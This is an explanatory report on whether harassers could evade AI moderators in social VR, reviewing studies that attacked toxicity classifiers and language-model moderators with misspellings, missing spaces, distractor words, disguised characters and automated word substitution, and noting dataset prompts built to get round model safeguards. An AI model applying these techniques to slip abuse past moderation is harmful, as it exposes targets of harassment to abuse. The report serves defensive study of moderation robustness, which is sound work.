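# Can users evade a generative AI moderator in social VR? Evidence from attacks on text classifiers

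## Generative moderators in social VR and what counts as evading one

Social virtual reality (social VR) is an online meeting place that people enter by putting on a headset. Each visitor appears as an avatar, a digital body that follows their movements in real time through sensors in the headset and hand controllers. People mostly talk aloud, and anyone standing close enough can listen. One popular service, VRChat, opened in 2017. *Trust and Safety in Social XR* (Redeker, Pfannenschmidt and colleagues, 2026), which compares VRChat's rules and safety tools with those of Meta's Horizon Worlds, reports that VRChat averaged about 45,000 people online at a time in March 2026 through the games shop Steam alone.

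Users can harass each other in social VR by voice or through an embodied channel, meaning any channel that depends on having an avatar (gesture, distance, touch, appearance, the handling of objects). Users report groping and stalking by other avatars, and human moderators cannot watch every room at once. Some researchers have therefore proposed a generative moderator, which is a language model or vision-language model that a developer asks, in words, to judge whether conduct breaks the rules. A vision-language model takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. Evading a generative moderator means changing abusive conduct so that the moderator misses it but the target still understands it.

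### How platforms moderate now

*Towards Leveraging AI-based Moderation to Address Emergent Harassment in Social Virtual Reality* (Schulenberg, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps in social VR moderation: flagging conduct, reviewing the flag, and imposing a punishment. In November 2022, people did all three on VRChat, Horizon Worlds and AltspaceVR, which has since closed.

Users under attack still do much of the moderation themselves. In VRChat, they can mute, block or report a harasser, or start a vote that may shut the harasser out of the room for an hour. They can also turn on a "safe mode", which switches off the voices and avatar features of everyone except their friends. Whoever runs the room can mute or warn users, or remove and ban them. Horizon Worlds adds a personal boundary that keeps other avatars about a metre away. Meta's staff used to watch incidents there invisibly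 as they happened, but Redeker and colleagues found that since June 2024 staff have only reviewed reports. Fiani, Bretin and colleagues (2023) object in *Big Buddy* that such tools require users to know how to use them, when those users may be children or new to the technology.

Social VR platforms have since added automated detection, but its coverage is uneven. VRChat uses a machine-learning model to check display names, profile text, world names and most other typed fields. It runs the model on its own hardware and tuned it on tens of thousands of examples labelled by people. The model does not check the chat boxes that users type in to talk to one another inside a world. VRChat's terms also reserve the right to monitor audio and video automatically, but the company has not described any check on speech or movement in comparable detail. Horizon Worlds has an optional "mute-assist" feature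 that detects profanity, shouting and other loud noise and silences the speaker for the listener.

Two of the platforms that moderated voice automatically have closed or shrunk. Rec Room's *State of Voice Moderation* describes machine-learning systems that checked speech in every public room in real time, but Rec Room closed on 1 June 2026. Meta announced in March 2026 that it would take Horizon Worlds off headsets, then partly reversed the decision within days, keeping older worlds in VR but not those built on its newer engine. *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR* (Luna, 2026) reported that by November the company was moving most of Worlds to a phone app for making and playing games.

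Roblox, a games platform with far more users than any dedicated social VR service, automates more of its moderation. It filters typed chat, moderates voice with machine learning, and analyses play for patterns such as one user repeatedly targeting another, according to PYMNTS's *Roblox Uses AI to Filter Billions of User Interactions in Real Time*. Human reviewers still handle ambiguous cases and appeals.

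None of these descriptions mentions a model that receives the rules in words, although VRChat does not specify what type of model it uses. On the public record, generative moderators in social VR are still research prototypes. *Safe Guard* (2024) detects spoken hate speech in VRChat with a language model, and *HarassGuard* (2026) detects physical harassment from video with a vision-language model. Social VR platforms may well adopt the technique. Text moderation elsewhere has been moving from older classifiers to language models, a shift that *EvoHarmBench* (2026) takes as its starting point, and Meta said in January 2025 that it would use language models for second opinions on some content.

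### One incident, from microphone to sanction

If a man in a public room follows a woman's avatar into a corner, insults her aloud and keeps reaching for her body, software has to capture this before a model can judge it. In Horizon Worlds, the headset keeps a rolling two-minute recording, which goes to Meta's moderators when they need to assess an incident. A generative moderator working live would instead need a continuous feed from the users' microphones or from a camera placed in the virtual room.

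The recording then has to be converted into a format the model accepts. For a moderator that works from text, speech-recognition software transcribes the insult. A plain transcript omits the tone of voice and may not show whom the man was addressing. For video, software samples still frames, perhaps one every second, because processing every frame takes too much computation. A quick grab between two frames is therefore missing from the model's input.

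The software then combines the developer's written rules, definitions and answer format with the transcript or frames to form a prompt. The model replies in text, for example that the content is harassment, what kind it is and why. Other software, or a person, turns the reply into a mute, a warning or a ban. Prototypes have neglected this last step. *Safety vs. Social Image* (2026), a study of protection against ableist harassment, criticises current detectors for stopping at detection and leaving open what the system should do next for the person under attack.

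A toxicity classifier would instead give the same transcript a score, say 0.83, and the platform would act if the score exceeded a threshold it had chosen, say 0.70. The classifier's rules are implicit in the labelled examples used to train it, so adding a rule requires new examples and more training. With a generative moderator, the platform can rewrite the prompt. *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) reports that Dave Willner, OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, emphasized this advantage at a Stanford conference, saying that a platform can test a policy change at once rather than over months of retraining. Willner has a company that sells such systems, but the difference he describes is real.

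The two kinds overlap somewhat, since developers can fine-tune a language model (train it further on labelled examples) until it returns little more than a label. The difference that matters for evasion is that a generative moderator receives the harasser's words in the same input as the developer's instructions.

### Counting what a moderator misses

Suppose a moderator reviews 100 harassing events and 1,000 harmless ones, and flags 80 of the harassing events and 30 of the harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harassing events it catches, is 80%, and its miss rate is the remaining 20%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless events it flags, is only 3%, but those 30 mistakes make up more than a quarter of its 110 flags.

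Suppose the people behind the 80 detected events try again, each altering the abuse, and 48 of the altered versions pass. A loose count puts the attack success rate at 48 out of 80, or 60%. In eight of the 48, however, the alteration is so heavy that the target no longer understands the abuse, so the harasser has failed. A stricter count excludes those eight and gives 40 out of 80, or 50%. The unchanged moderator now catches only 32 of the 92 events that are still harassing, so its recall has fallen from 80% to about 35%.

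Platforms also accept a worse result on one of these measures to get a better result on another. VRChat aims for a false positive rate below 1% on typed text, which would mean fewer than ten wrong flags in the example. It admits that this target has made a high detection rate hard to maintain, and it has not published the detection rate.

*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026) gives a sense of how a prompted language model performs on real game chat. To find unsafe conversations that Roblox's filter had let through, the researchers prompted an open-weight language model, gpt-oss-120b, with worked examples and checked it against 2,000 conversations they had labelled by hand. Its recall was 71%, and fewer than a third of its flags were correct. Nobody in those chats was trying to evade gpt-oss-120b, because they could not have known it would process their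 messages.

### Ordinary error and evasion

Those misses are ordinary errors, and a generative moderator would make many of them in social VR even if no one tried to evade it. One user Schulenberg and colleagues interviewed doubted that an AI could cope with heavy accents, background noise, languages other than English, or hints. A moderator can also mistake acceptable speech for abuse. Bernard describes tests by Kristina Gligoric of Johns Hopkins University and her team in which language models failed to distinguish counterspeech (quoting a hateful view to oppose it) from the hateful speech itself in at least 15 to 20% of cases.

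A miss counts as evasion when the harasser changed his behavior to cause it. Evasion and ordinary error can look the same to an observer. Many Roblox players are children who misspell words innocently, so an odd spelling in a hostile message is little evidence of evasion by itself. What came before the message is better evidence, so Kaushik and Hasan studied what users typed after the filter had masked their earlier messages. A moderator's recall on a fixed set of recordings measures only ordinary error, not evasion. But evasion starts with ordinary error, because a user who notices that the moderator handles noise poorly can then add noise on purpose.

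A user can try to evade a moderator in broadly three ways. The most familiar is to alter the message. Obfuscation changes the spelling or symbols but leaves the wording recognisable, while paraphrase expresses the same abuse in different words. Either can work against a classifier as well as a generative moderator.

Users can also exploit what the sensors fail to record. A moderator that receives only speech cannot detect a gesture, and VRChat's text check does not apply to a chat box. Some sessions may also go unchecked. George Ng, co-founder of the moderation company GGWP, reports in *Tackling the Unique Challenges of Moderating Social VR at Scale* that checking the riskiest 10% or so of sessions surfaced about 52% of recorded incidents across several VR titles. This is good news for developers on small budgets, as Ng says, but it leaves nearly half of the recorded incidents in sessions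 that no one checked, along with whatever went unrecorded. Harassers already use gaps of this kind against simpler tools. Redeker and colleagues describe a comic artist who had blocked a man on VRChat. He sought out her friends and joined their conversations. Because the block hid him from her, she saw only her friends, apparently talking to themselves.

The remaining way to evade a moderator is to persuade it, which applies only to generative moderators. The harasser's words are part of the model's input, so they can include an excuse, a false account of the context or an argument against the verdict. Extra words may also shift a classifier's score, but not because the classifier evaluates the reasons they give.

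### What an ordinary user knows and sees

Almost no users in a social VR room know which model the platform's moderator runs on, what its prompt contains or what threshold it uses. They know roughly what it covers because platforms announce this. They can learn more only from how the moderator reacts, and how much they can learn depends on the channel.

Users get the quickest feedback on typed text. VRChat shows an error when it rejects a name or a profile, and the rejection leaves no mark on the account. This is fair to people the model wrongly blocked, but it also lets everyone else try again without penalty. Horizon Worlds tells sanctioned users by notification and email what they did and which policy it broke, which is informative but slow. Mute-assist works on the listener's side, so the speaker may never learn that it has acted. Voice bans can also be opaque. In *Voice chat moderation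 AI frequently hallucinates, resulting in a false ban*, a user on Roblox's developer forum asks for notices that state the reason for a ban, though one complaint doesn't show how common the problem is. Someone who reports a user on VRChat learns that the company has processed the case, but not what happened to the accused.

Online platforms cannot always withhold such feedback, because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires them to give users reasons for a restriction and to disclose whether they used automation in imposing it. Redeker and colleagues point out that no court has yet tested how these duties apply to immersive worlds.

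The Roblox study is the best available evidence of how users respond to feedback from a moderator. Roblox replaces forbidden text with hash signs that the sender can see in the chat window. Kaushik and Hasan examined about two million messages from 105,214 users in four games and found that the filter had masked all or part of some 88,000, around 4%. They then read 12,612 messages to see what 94 users did next. These users respelled words, replaced them with code words, spread a sentence over several lines, and tried one variant after another. One commented in the chat on what the filter was masking and kept adjusting. This is adaptive evasion, in which users base each attempt on how the moderator handled the previous one.

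The study does not show how common such behaviour is, because the researchers chose users with at least seven masked messages. It also gives no attack success rate. Some of its code words are uncertain. The researchers recovered the chat from screen recordings, and their text-recognition software often misread hash signs as the digit 4. Several of the substitutes they list contain a 4, so a few of these may be words that Roblox had masked. The study covers only typed chat, with a filter that acts within moments.

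As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a social VR moderator, generative or otherwise, against people trying to evade it. Schulenberg and colleagues asked users what they expected of an AI moderator. Fiani and colleagues came closer to a test. In their study, 43 children built block towers in a virtual classroom while a moderator named Big Buddy dealt with a player who disrupted their game. But a researcher operated Big Buddy behind the scenes, and the disruptive player was fictitious and had no reason to evade moderation.

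## Google's Perspective and Twitch's AutoMod: abuse with altered spelling

Researchers have been trying to evade text filters since at least 2017, and much of their work concerns Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google and its unit Jigsaw. A website sends Perspective a comment and receives a score from 0 to 100% for how likely readers are to find it toxic. Perspective's developers defined a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. They gathered millions of comments from publishers, asked panels of ten people to rate them, and trained the classifier on the ratings. The New York Times planned to run all reader comments through Perspective and pass the abusive ones to its human moderators.

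Perspective came with a public demonstration page where anyone could type a phrase and immediately see its score. The developers said they wanted to explore the classifier's strengths and weaknesses in the open, and outsiders soon found some weaknesses.

### Nine insults and nine denials

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine insulting phrases about climate change, Brexit and the US election from Perspective's demonstration page. They changed only the insulting words, misspelling them or putting dots or spaces between the letters, and the phrases stayed easy to read. On 24 February 2017, the original phrases received toxicity scores between 79% and 91%, and the altered ones between 2% and 20%. Misspelling "stupid" lowered the score for "It's stupid and wrong" from 89% to 17%. The score for a comment calling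 Trump voters morons fell from 80% to 13%.

They also negated the insults, and all nine negated versions still scored between 65% and 84%. "It's not stupid and wrong," for example, scored 83%. A platform that blocked anything scoring above 50% would have let through all nine insults with altered spelling and blocked all nine negated versions.

Nine phrases is a small sample, and the researchers assumed an attacker who keeps trying alterations until the score drops. Random misspellings worked less well. But an alteration that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, so a user could build up a list of spellings that pass. VRChat users can practise on names and profiles in much the same way, although they see only a pass or a failure, not a score.

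### Why the scores fell

Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, describe Perspective's early models as working from a "bag of words". Such a model uses the words in a comment but ignores their order. Software first splits the comment into words, usually at spaces and punctuation marks, a step called tokenisation. It then looks up each word in a fixed vocabulary and replaces any word it cannot find with the same placeholder, "unknown", so the model cannot distinguish a misspelled insult from a misspelled harmless word. A dot in the middle of a word can also make the software split it into two meaningless pieces.

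A toy classifier shows how much a score can depend on one word. Suppose it starts at −1.9 and adds 3.7 for "stupid", 0.3 for "wrong" and nothing for "it's" or "and". "It's stupid and wrong" then totals 2.1, which the standard logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^−x), converts to a score of 89%. If a misspelling turns "stupid" into an unknown word with no weight, the total drops to −1.6 and the score to 17%. Adding "not", with a weight of −0.5, to the correctly spelled phrase gives 1.6, or 83%. The weights are made up to reproduce Perspective's three scores for this phrase, and the real models were more complicated. But Hosseini and colleagues noticed that Perspective gave most misspelled or random words the same score, 34%, which would be expected if it treated them all as one unknown word.

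The toy example also shows why the two kinds of error occur together. The word "stupid" has almost all the influence on the score, so an insult goes undetected when the word is removed, while a sentence denying that someone is stupid is flagged as abuse.

### Correcting the spelling first

Hosseini and colleagues suggested three defences: training the classifier on altered insults, running a spell-checker first, and temporarily blocking users who repeatedly fail the check. They doubted that anyone could train a model on every variant of every word, and warned that spell-checking might raise more false alarms.

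Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano tried a version of the second defence. They took 24 toxic comments from Perspective's website and had a program generate 2,000 altered versions of each, 1,000 moderately corrupted and 1,000 severely corrupted. The average score fell below 50% for 18 of the 24 comments at the moderate level and for 22 at the severe level, which confirmed the 2017 result on a much larger scale.

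Their shield compares each comment with a list of insulting terms, looks for near matches, and replaces them with the normal spelling before Perspective sees the text. For most comments, it restored the average score to within three percentage points of the original. The exceptions were three comments at the moderate level and four at the severe level, the worst of which stayed 26 points short. The shield roughly doubled processing time. For denials, they proposed a second filter that deletes phrases such as "not stupid" before scoring.

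However, the test favoured the shield. The researchers built the list by running the words of the same 24 comments through Perspective and keeping those that scored above 50%, so every insult in the test was on it. The list also included terms that are not insults, such as "nationalists" and "an abortion". The researchers also altered the spellings with the scheme the spelling corrector was designed to undo. On a real platform, someone would have to keep the list up to date, and users could switch to an insult that was not on it.

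Spelling correction remains attractive because a platform can add it without retraining its classifier. Meta published a later version in *Adversarial Text Normalization* (2022) and says it restores normal performance on altered text with little computation.

### Missing spaces and a friendly word

Users can also try to evade a classifier by removing spaces, without changing any letters. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tested seven published hate-speech classifiers, five based on words and two on short runs of characters. In one attack, they removed all the spaces from a hateful message. A word-based classifier then processes the whole message as a single unknown word, so the result depends on how it handles unknown words. To make a "harmless" result more likely, the researchers added one friendly word, "love".

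F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct). The five word-based classifiers started with F1 scores between 0.36 and 0.79 and fell to 0.01 or lower. The two character-based ones fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. Removing the spaces around an insult doesn't change the sequences of characters inside it, so the character-based classifiers could still use those sequences.

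The friendly word is an example of a distractor, harmless text that dilutes the signal of the abusive text around it. When Gröndahl and colleagues left the spaces in and added between 10 and 50 common English words to each hateful message, even the character-based classifiers dropped to about 0.5. Most text classifiers weigh the evidence for one label against the evidence for the other. This makes sense for sorting film reviews but not for detecting abuse, because a message with one hateful sentence is hateful however much friendly text surrounds it.

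Some of these attacks had good remedies. Training on padded messages brought the character-based classifiers back to an F1 of around 0.7. They also withstood missing spaces if the developer removed all spaces from the training and test text, which lowered F1 by no more than 0.03. The word-based classifiers had no comparable remedy for missing spaces, and their F1 was 0.02 or lower even after retraining.

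Perspective had changed by then. When Gröndahl and colleagues re-entered the altered phrases from 2017, eight of the nine now scored above 50%. But when they removed the spaces and added the friendly word, all nine scored 37% or less. Perspective called comments scoring below 40% unlikely to seem toxic. The researchers accepted that text without spaces is harder to read, but judged that a determined reader could recover the message.

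### Attacking without seeing the score

Chat users rarely see a classifier's score, so in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) designed an attack that needs no access to the classifier. They identified the 50,000 words most often associated with abuse in a public collection of 1.8 million comments labelled for toxicity. A program then altered those words wherever they occurred in a separate set of test comments, by shuffling the inner letters, substituting look-alike letters from other alphabets or swapping in a similarly spelled word. It also copied harmless parts of each comment to the end as distractors.

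One of the attacked classifiers used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 that was then among the best for classifying text. Its recall fell from 91% to 60% on Wikipedia comments and from 72% to 34% on tweets. The recall of a simple word-weighting classifier fell from 82% to 34% on the Wikipedia comments. BERT may have lost less there because it splits unfamiliar words into familiar pieces instead of discarding them, but a scrambled insult seldom splits into the same pieces as the original.

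The researchers also checked whether the altered comments were still abusive, as the stricter count of attack success requires. Ten people gave 800 ratings to original and altered versions of 200 comments, and no one saw both versions of the same comment. They rated the original as more toxic in 14% of cases, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. These ratings are better evidence than the researchers' own impression, though they don't prove that the two versions are equally hurtful.

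Altered spelling hurt detection far more than distractors did. On the Wikipedia comments, BERT's recall was 61% with altered spelling alone and 88% with distractors alone. This makes sense because altered spelling removes the evidence of abuse, while a distractor only dilutes it.

As a defence, Kurita and colleagues trained a model to guess the original word from an altered one and the words around it. Context is necessary because some altered words are also real words. "Duck" can stand in for a swear word, and only the rest of the sentence shows whether the writer means the bird. A classifier built on this model had slightly higher recall than BERT on altered spelling (64% against 61%) but lower recall with distractors (81% against 88%). With both kinds of alteration at once, both classifiers had 60% recall.

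Training both classifiers on altered comments and averaging their scores worked best, raising recall to 80%. That recovered much of the loss but was still below the 91% of unaltered comments that BERT had caught. Training on altered comments also made BERT slightly less accurate on ordinary ones. The defenders also knew which kinds of alteration to expect, because they trained and tested on the same kinds.

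### Perspective reads characters, then closes

Jigsaw eventually stopped relying on a fixed vocabulary. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that reads text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters (an unaccented English letter takes one). At each position, the model scores how useful blocks of one, two, three and four bytes are, then blends them according to those scores. It learns how to score them during training. The model can represent any spelling, and changing one letter affects only the blocks that contain it.

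To test the new model, Lees and colleagues replaced letters throughout a set of English comments with symbols that resemble them, at rates from 0 to 50%. None of the models had trained on text altered this way. The new model outperformed the old Perspective and two other multilingual models at every rate above zero, but all of them got worse as the rate rose. After further training on comments with 30% of the letters altered, the new model fully recovered its performance, ranking a random toxic comment above a random harmless one 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Lees and colleagues say that their alterations are not a realistic sample. A real evader would alter the insult and leave most of the sentence alone.

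They also tested the new model on veiled abuse, such as microaggressions. Even after training on the task, it ranked comments correctly only about 61% of the time. Reading characters cannot fix this, because such abuse is spelled normally and lies in what the comments imply.

The new model went live in December 2021 for ten additional languages. English and the other existing languages kept their old models at that point, and Jigsaw planned to move them over gradually. In *Critical Perspectives*, Rosenblatt, Piedras and Wilkins tested Perspective after the update with their own benchmark and still found "troubling shortcomings". By the time of Kahu and Ahuja's *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025), the misspellings of 2017 had stopped working, but other surface changes still got through. Researchers continued to attack Perspective with automated methods in 2025 and 2026.

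Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 and will not help its users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw's stated reasons are that AI has advanced and that demand for a standalone toxicity service has fallen. Some websites that depend on Perspective will presumably replace it with a language model.

### An audit of Twitch's AutoMod

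Perspective only supplies a score, and each website decides how to use it. AutoMod is a complete filter in daily use on Twitch, a live-streaming service where viewers type messages in a chat beside the video. It can hold back several kinds of unwanted message, including discrimination and slurs, and the streamer sets it to one of five levels, from no filtering to maximum. Live chat resembles conversation in social VR in that a filter must work within moments.

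Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited AutoMod from outside in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*. They opened streaming channels with no other viewers, where one automated account posted messages in the chat, a second recorded which messages appeared, and a third recorded which ones AutoMod held back and why. They sent more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets of hateful and harmless text, with the discrimination filters set to maximum.

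AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages. It caught 19% of social media posts that every annotator had called offensive, and only 6 to 7% of the hateful messages in two collections of implicit hate, which expresses contempt through stereotypes and insinuation. Stricter settings hardly helped; on one of the implicit collections, the share it caught rose from 5.3% at the lowest active level to 6.4% at the highest.

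AutoMod caught the largest share of hateful messages, 41%, in a collection that people had written specifically to fool hate-speech classifiers. But it also flagged 41% of the harmless messages in that collection, so a flagged message was no more likely to be hateful than an unflagged one.

Shukla and colleagues then looked for the cause. About 90% of the missed messages contained no swear words, while 73% of the false alarms in the collection written to fool classifiers contained them. In a more direct test, they took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced the neutral name of the targeted group with a slur. AutoMod blocked all 110, although the messages were already hostile without the slur.

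The researchers also ran the reverse test, using harmless statements. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to use 20 sensitive phrases in educational or encouraging sentences, such as one saying that all LGBTQ people should live freely. Twitch's rules allow sensitive words in an empowering context, but AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at maximum. Perspective had the same problem with "not stupid" eight years earlier, in 2017.

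The last test used altered spelling. AutoMod caught all 50 offensive phrases in their normal spelling, but only 42% when GPT-4o respelled them by sound. It caught about 20% with extra spaces or punctuation and 4% with symbols in place of some letters. It caught none of the phrases spelled backwards, though many readers would miss those too. The test was small, and GPT-4o wrote a new sentence around each variant, so the wording changed along with the spelling. The differences are still too large to blame on the sentences. AutoMod recognised nearly every variant of a few of the most notorious slurs, which suggests that Twitch has worked on the words it considers worst.

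AutoMod also checked each message separately. It blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether the researchers sent them alone or mixed with 100 harmless ones, and changing the order of messages never changed the result. A user who finds a spelling that passes can therefore expect it to pass again. The researchers had more trouble with Twitch's account-level protections. Twitch kept banning their automated accounts, probably on suspicion of fraud, so they had to create 30. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues had suggested a similar defence, which was to block users who repeatedly fail the check. Such a defence works however an insult is spelled, but an ordinary user who sends a few messages an hour looks much less suspicious than a program that sends thousands.

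Users can evade a detector that relies on specific words by changing those words. Evasion takes more effort if the detector corrects spelling or processes text by character instead of by word, and a platform may well find these defenses worthwhile. Neither defense helps when a user expresses contempt without a slur.

A language model should do better on both counts, since it was trained on a great deal of misspelled text and can use the rest of a sentence to work out a strange word. Shukla and colleagues gave seven language models Twitch's guidelines and asked whether each of 10,000 comments broke them, which is how a generative moderator works. AutoMod compared poorly with the models, but the study did not repeat the spelling test on them.

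### Language models and disguised characters

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on altered Chinese writing in *SinoGlyphBench*. Many Chinese characters consist of smaller parts, so a user can disguise one by writing its parts side by side, or by replacing a part with a similar-looking symbol from another script. Two people who saw 572 altered characters without context still identified 99% of them correctly.

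The researchers selected 980 short texts from existing collections of harmful Chinese content and made altered versions of each, changing only the words that decide the verdict, only the background, or both. Twelve models from six developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, labelled every text as hostile to a group, abusive in some other way, harmless, or too unclear to judge. Newer models have come out since. The researchers compared each verdict on an altered text with the same model's verdict on the original, which gave 176,916 pairs.

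Altering characters raised the miss rate for harmful texts by 6.1 percentage points and the false positive rate by 4.7 points. The models still correctly classified 75.7% of the texts they had classified correctly before the changes. Altering the words that decided the verdict harmed performance more than altering the background text. Altering both harmed it most, raising the miss rate by 12.5 points.

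Depending on the alteration, AutoMod still flagged between none and 42% of the abusive phrases it had caught in their original form. The language models still correctly classified 74% of the hostile texts and 65% of the abusive texts they had classified correctly before alteration. These figures understate how often the models still recognised harm, because a change from "hostile" to "abusive" counts as a loss in that study. The comparison is rough, and the size of the gap is uncertain, because the two studies differ in language, alterations and texts. But the language models clearly depended much less on the exact written form.

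The models made more errors on the original texts than the altered spelling added. Averaging the published results by label gives an accuracy of about 50% on the original texts and 45% on the altered ones. The low accuracy on the original texts is partly due to the difficulty of the task, since two people labelling the same texts often disagreed before they reconciled their answers. Many verdicts were also unstable. Altering the spelling made about a quarter of the correct verdicts wrong, but it also made a good number of the wrong ones right, so accuracy fell by only five points.

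Robustness varied widely between models. On a smaller set of 157 texts with both the deciding words and the background altered, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview kept 98% of its correct verdicts when characters were split into parts and about 92% when they contained look-alike symbols. GPT-5.5 kept 83% and 67%, respectively. Intern-S1-Pro, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, kept only 52% and 43%, so size alone does not make a model robust. A platform that wants to resist disguised writing has to test the particular model it intends to use.

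Warning the models in the prompt that the text might contain deliberate disguises raised the average share of correct verdicts they kept only slightly, from 83.6% to 84.6% for split characters and from 76.2% to 77.6% for look-alike symbols. GPT-5.5 gained more, rising from 67% to 77% on the fully altered texts with look-alike symbols. Even the prompt without the warning included instructions to copy out the text and work out the intended message before judging it, so a moderator with a simpler prompt might do worse. Showing the text to the model as a picture often helped with look-alike symbols but could make split characters harder to read.

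Because the models wrote down each step, Wang and colleagues could see where the errors first appeared. In about 25% of cases the model copied the text wrongly, and in another 12% it copied the text adequately but failed to recover the message. In 33% it recovered the message well enough but still chose the wrong label. These shares depend on how closely a copy has to match the original, but under every standard the researchers tried, the models often mislabelled messages they had recovered, so better reading would solve only part of the problem.

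The rise in false positives affects people who are not trying to evade moderation. Wang and colleagues warn platforms against treating unusual writing as a sign of abuse, because dialect, playful typography and carelessness can look like deliberate evasion.

SinoGlyphBench probably understates what a persistent user could achieve, because its alterations came from a fixed catalogue and nobody revised them after seeing a verdict. Misses rose by 12.5 points on fully altered texts, or about one in eight. If each attempt independently had that chance of passing, six attempts would succeed more often than not. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that recognises one disguise will often recognise the next, so a user would probably need more than six. *EvoHarmBench* examines this kind of repeated rewriting directly.

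## HateBench: automated word changes against commercial detectors

A program can revise a hateful message many more times than a person would, checking the detector's score after each change. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how often such a program gets hateful messages past Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation service and an open-source classifier called TweetHate.

HateBench first built a dataset by asking six language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to say something good, bad or neutral about 34 groups defined by race, religion, sexuality, disability and similar traits. Some prompts were designed to get round the models' safeguards. Two people labelled each reply, and a third joined in when they disagreed. Excluding refusals, the dataset contains 3,641 hateful texts and 4,197 harmless ones.

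HateBench ran eight detectors on the unaltered texts. Two of the better ones, Perspective and Moderation, caught 87% and 90% of the hateful texts, with F1 scores of 0.82 and 0.85. But Perspective's F1 was only 0.68 on comments written by people and 0.62 on texts by GPT-4, which swore in about half of its harmless replies.

Shen and colleagues based the attacks on 120 hateful texts that Perspective, Moderation and TweetHate had all flagged. They simulated two kinds of "hate campaign". In one, the program queries the detector itself while revising a message. In the other, the attacker first trains a substitute model to imitate the detector, then revises the message against the substitute.

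### How the program chooses words

Most of the attacks first find which words influence the detector's score. The program leaves out one word at a time, sends the rest to the detector, and records how much the score changes. It then tries replacements for the most influential words, keeps those that lower the score, and stops when the detector no longer flags the message.

The attacks differ mainly in the replacements they use. DeepWordBug obfuscates words by misspelling them. PWWS and TextFooler swap in synonyms, which amounts to paraphrasing one word at a time, and TextBugger uses both misspellings and synonyms. TextFooler also checks that each new word is close in meaning to the old one and fits the surrounding text. A fifth attack uses a small language model to paraphrase the whole message.

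Shen and colleagues report the attack success rate, the share of words changed, the number of queries and a similarity score. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), a comparison of defences against word substitution, explains how researchers usually compute such a score. A sentence encoder turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. The similarity of vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

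Each request for a score counts as one query. For a 50-word message, the program needs about 50 queries to rank the words, and trying 20 synonyms for each of four words would add another 80.

### The 2026 rerun

In the original study, the four attacks that alter letters or single words got 78% to 97% of the texts past Perspective. They changed 12% to 18% of the words and used 126 to 504 queries per text on average.

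In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments. They attacked the same 120 texts, another 120 drawn at random from the same dataset, and 120 from a new dataset they had generated with nine language models. GPT-4 and the two newer OpenAI models they added produced no hateful text this time, so the hateful text in the new dataset came from older or smaller models.

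The table shows Becker and colleagues' results for Perspective on the new dataset. The OpenAI columns compare the original study's results for the older Moderation model with the rerun's results for its successor, both on the original 120 texts.

| Attack | Passed Perspective | Queries per text (Perspective) | Passed OpenAI's older model | Passed OpenAI's newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (letters) | 79.2% | 139 | 72.8% | 71.1% |
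| TextBugger (letters and words) | 89.2% | 193 | 83.3% | 77.2% |
| PWWS (words) | 81.7% | 598 | 90.3% | 86.0% |
| TextFooler (words) | 91.7% | 429 | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| TextFooler, leaving group names alone | 80.8% | 567 | 95.5% | 82.5% |
| Paraphrase (whole text) | 84.2% | 18 | 93.9% | 92.0% |

The four attacks on letters and single words succeeded against Perspective on about 79% to 92% of the new texts, with roughly 140 to 600 queries each. They succeeded on 77% to 97% of the original texts and 72% to 88% of the fresh draw. The original texts were probably too easy, since OpenAI's older model scored six of them low enough to pass before anyone had altered them.

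OpenAI's newer model resisted five of the six attacks better than the older one. Becker and colleagues report an average improvement of about five percentage points, but they averaged the sizes of the differences regardless of direction. TextFooler did slightly better against the newer model, and counting that as a loss reduces the average improvement to about four points. With 120 texts, chance alone could move any of these percentages by several points. The most convincing change is the 13-point drop in success for the version of TextFooler that leaves group names unchanged, because its texts are the most likely to remain abusive.

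### Whether the altered message is still abusive

Detectors often rely heavily on the name of the group under attack, much as AutoMod relied on slurs. In *HateBench*, "gay" was the most influential word for all three target detectors. A program that finds and replaces influential words will therefore often replace the group's name, and the changed message may no longer be about that group.

Three of the researchers checked altered versions of 30 texts for each attack and detector to see whether each was still hateful and still targeted the same group. Between 71% and 100% of the versions with changed letters or single words met both conditions, compared with 35% to 44% of the whole-text paraphrases.

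Multiplying the share of texts that got past the detector by the share of checked versions that were still equally hateful gives a rough version of the stricter count of attack success. TextFooler got 97% of the texts past Perspective, but only 73% of the checked versions were still equally hateful, so its stricter success rate was about 71%. When the researchers stopped it from changing words for groups, only 85% got past, but 95% of the checked versions were still equally hateful, which raised the stricter rate to about 81%. Paraphrase's success rate fell from 82% to about 29% on the stricter count.

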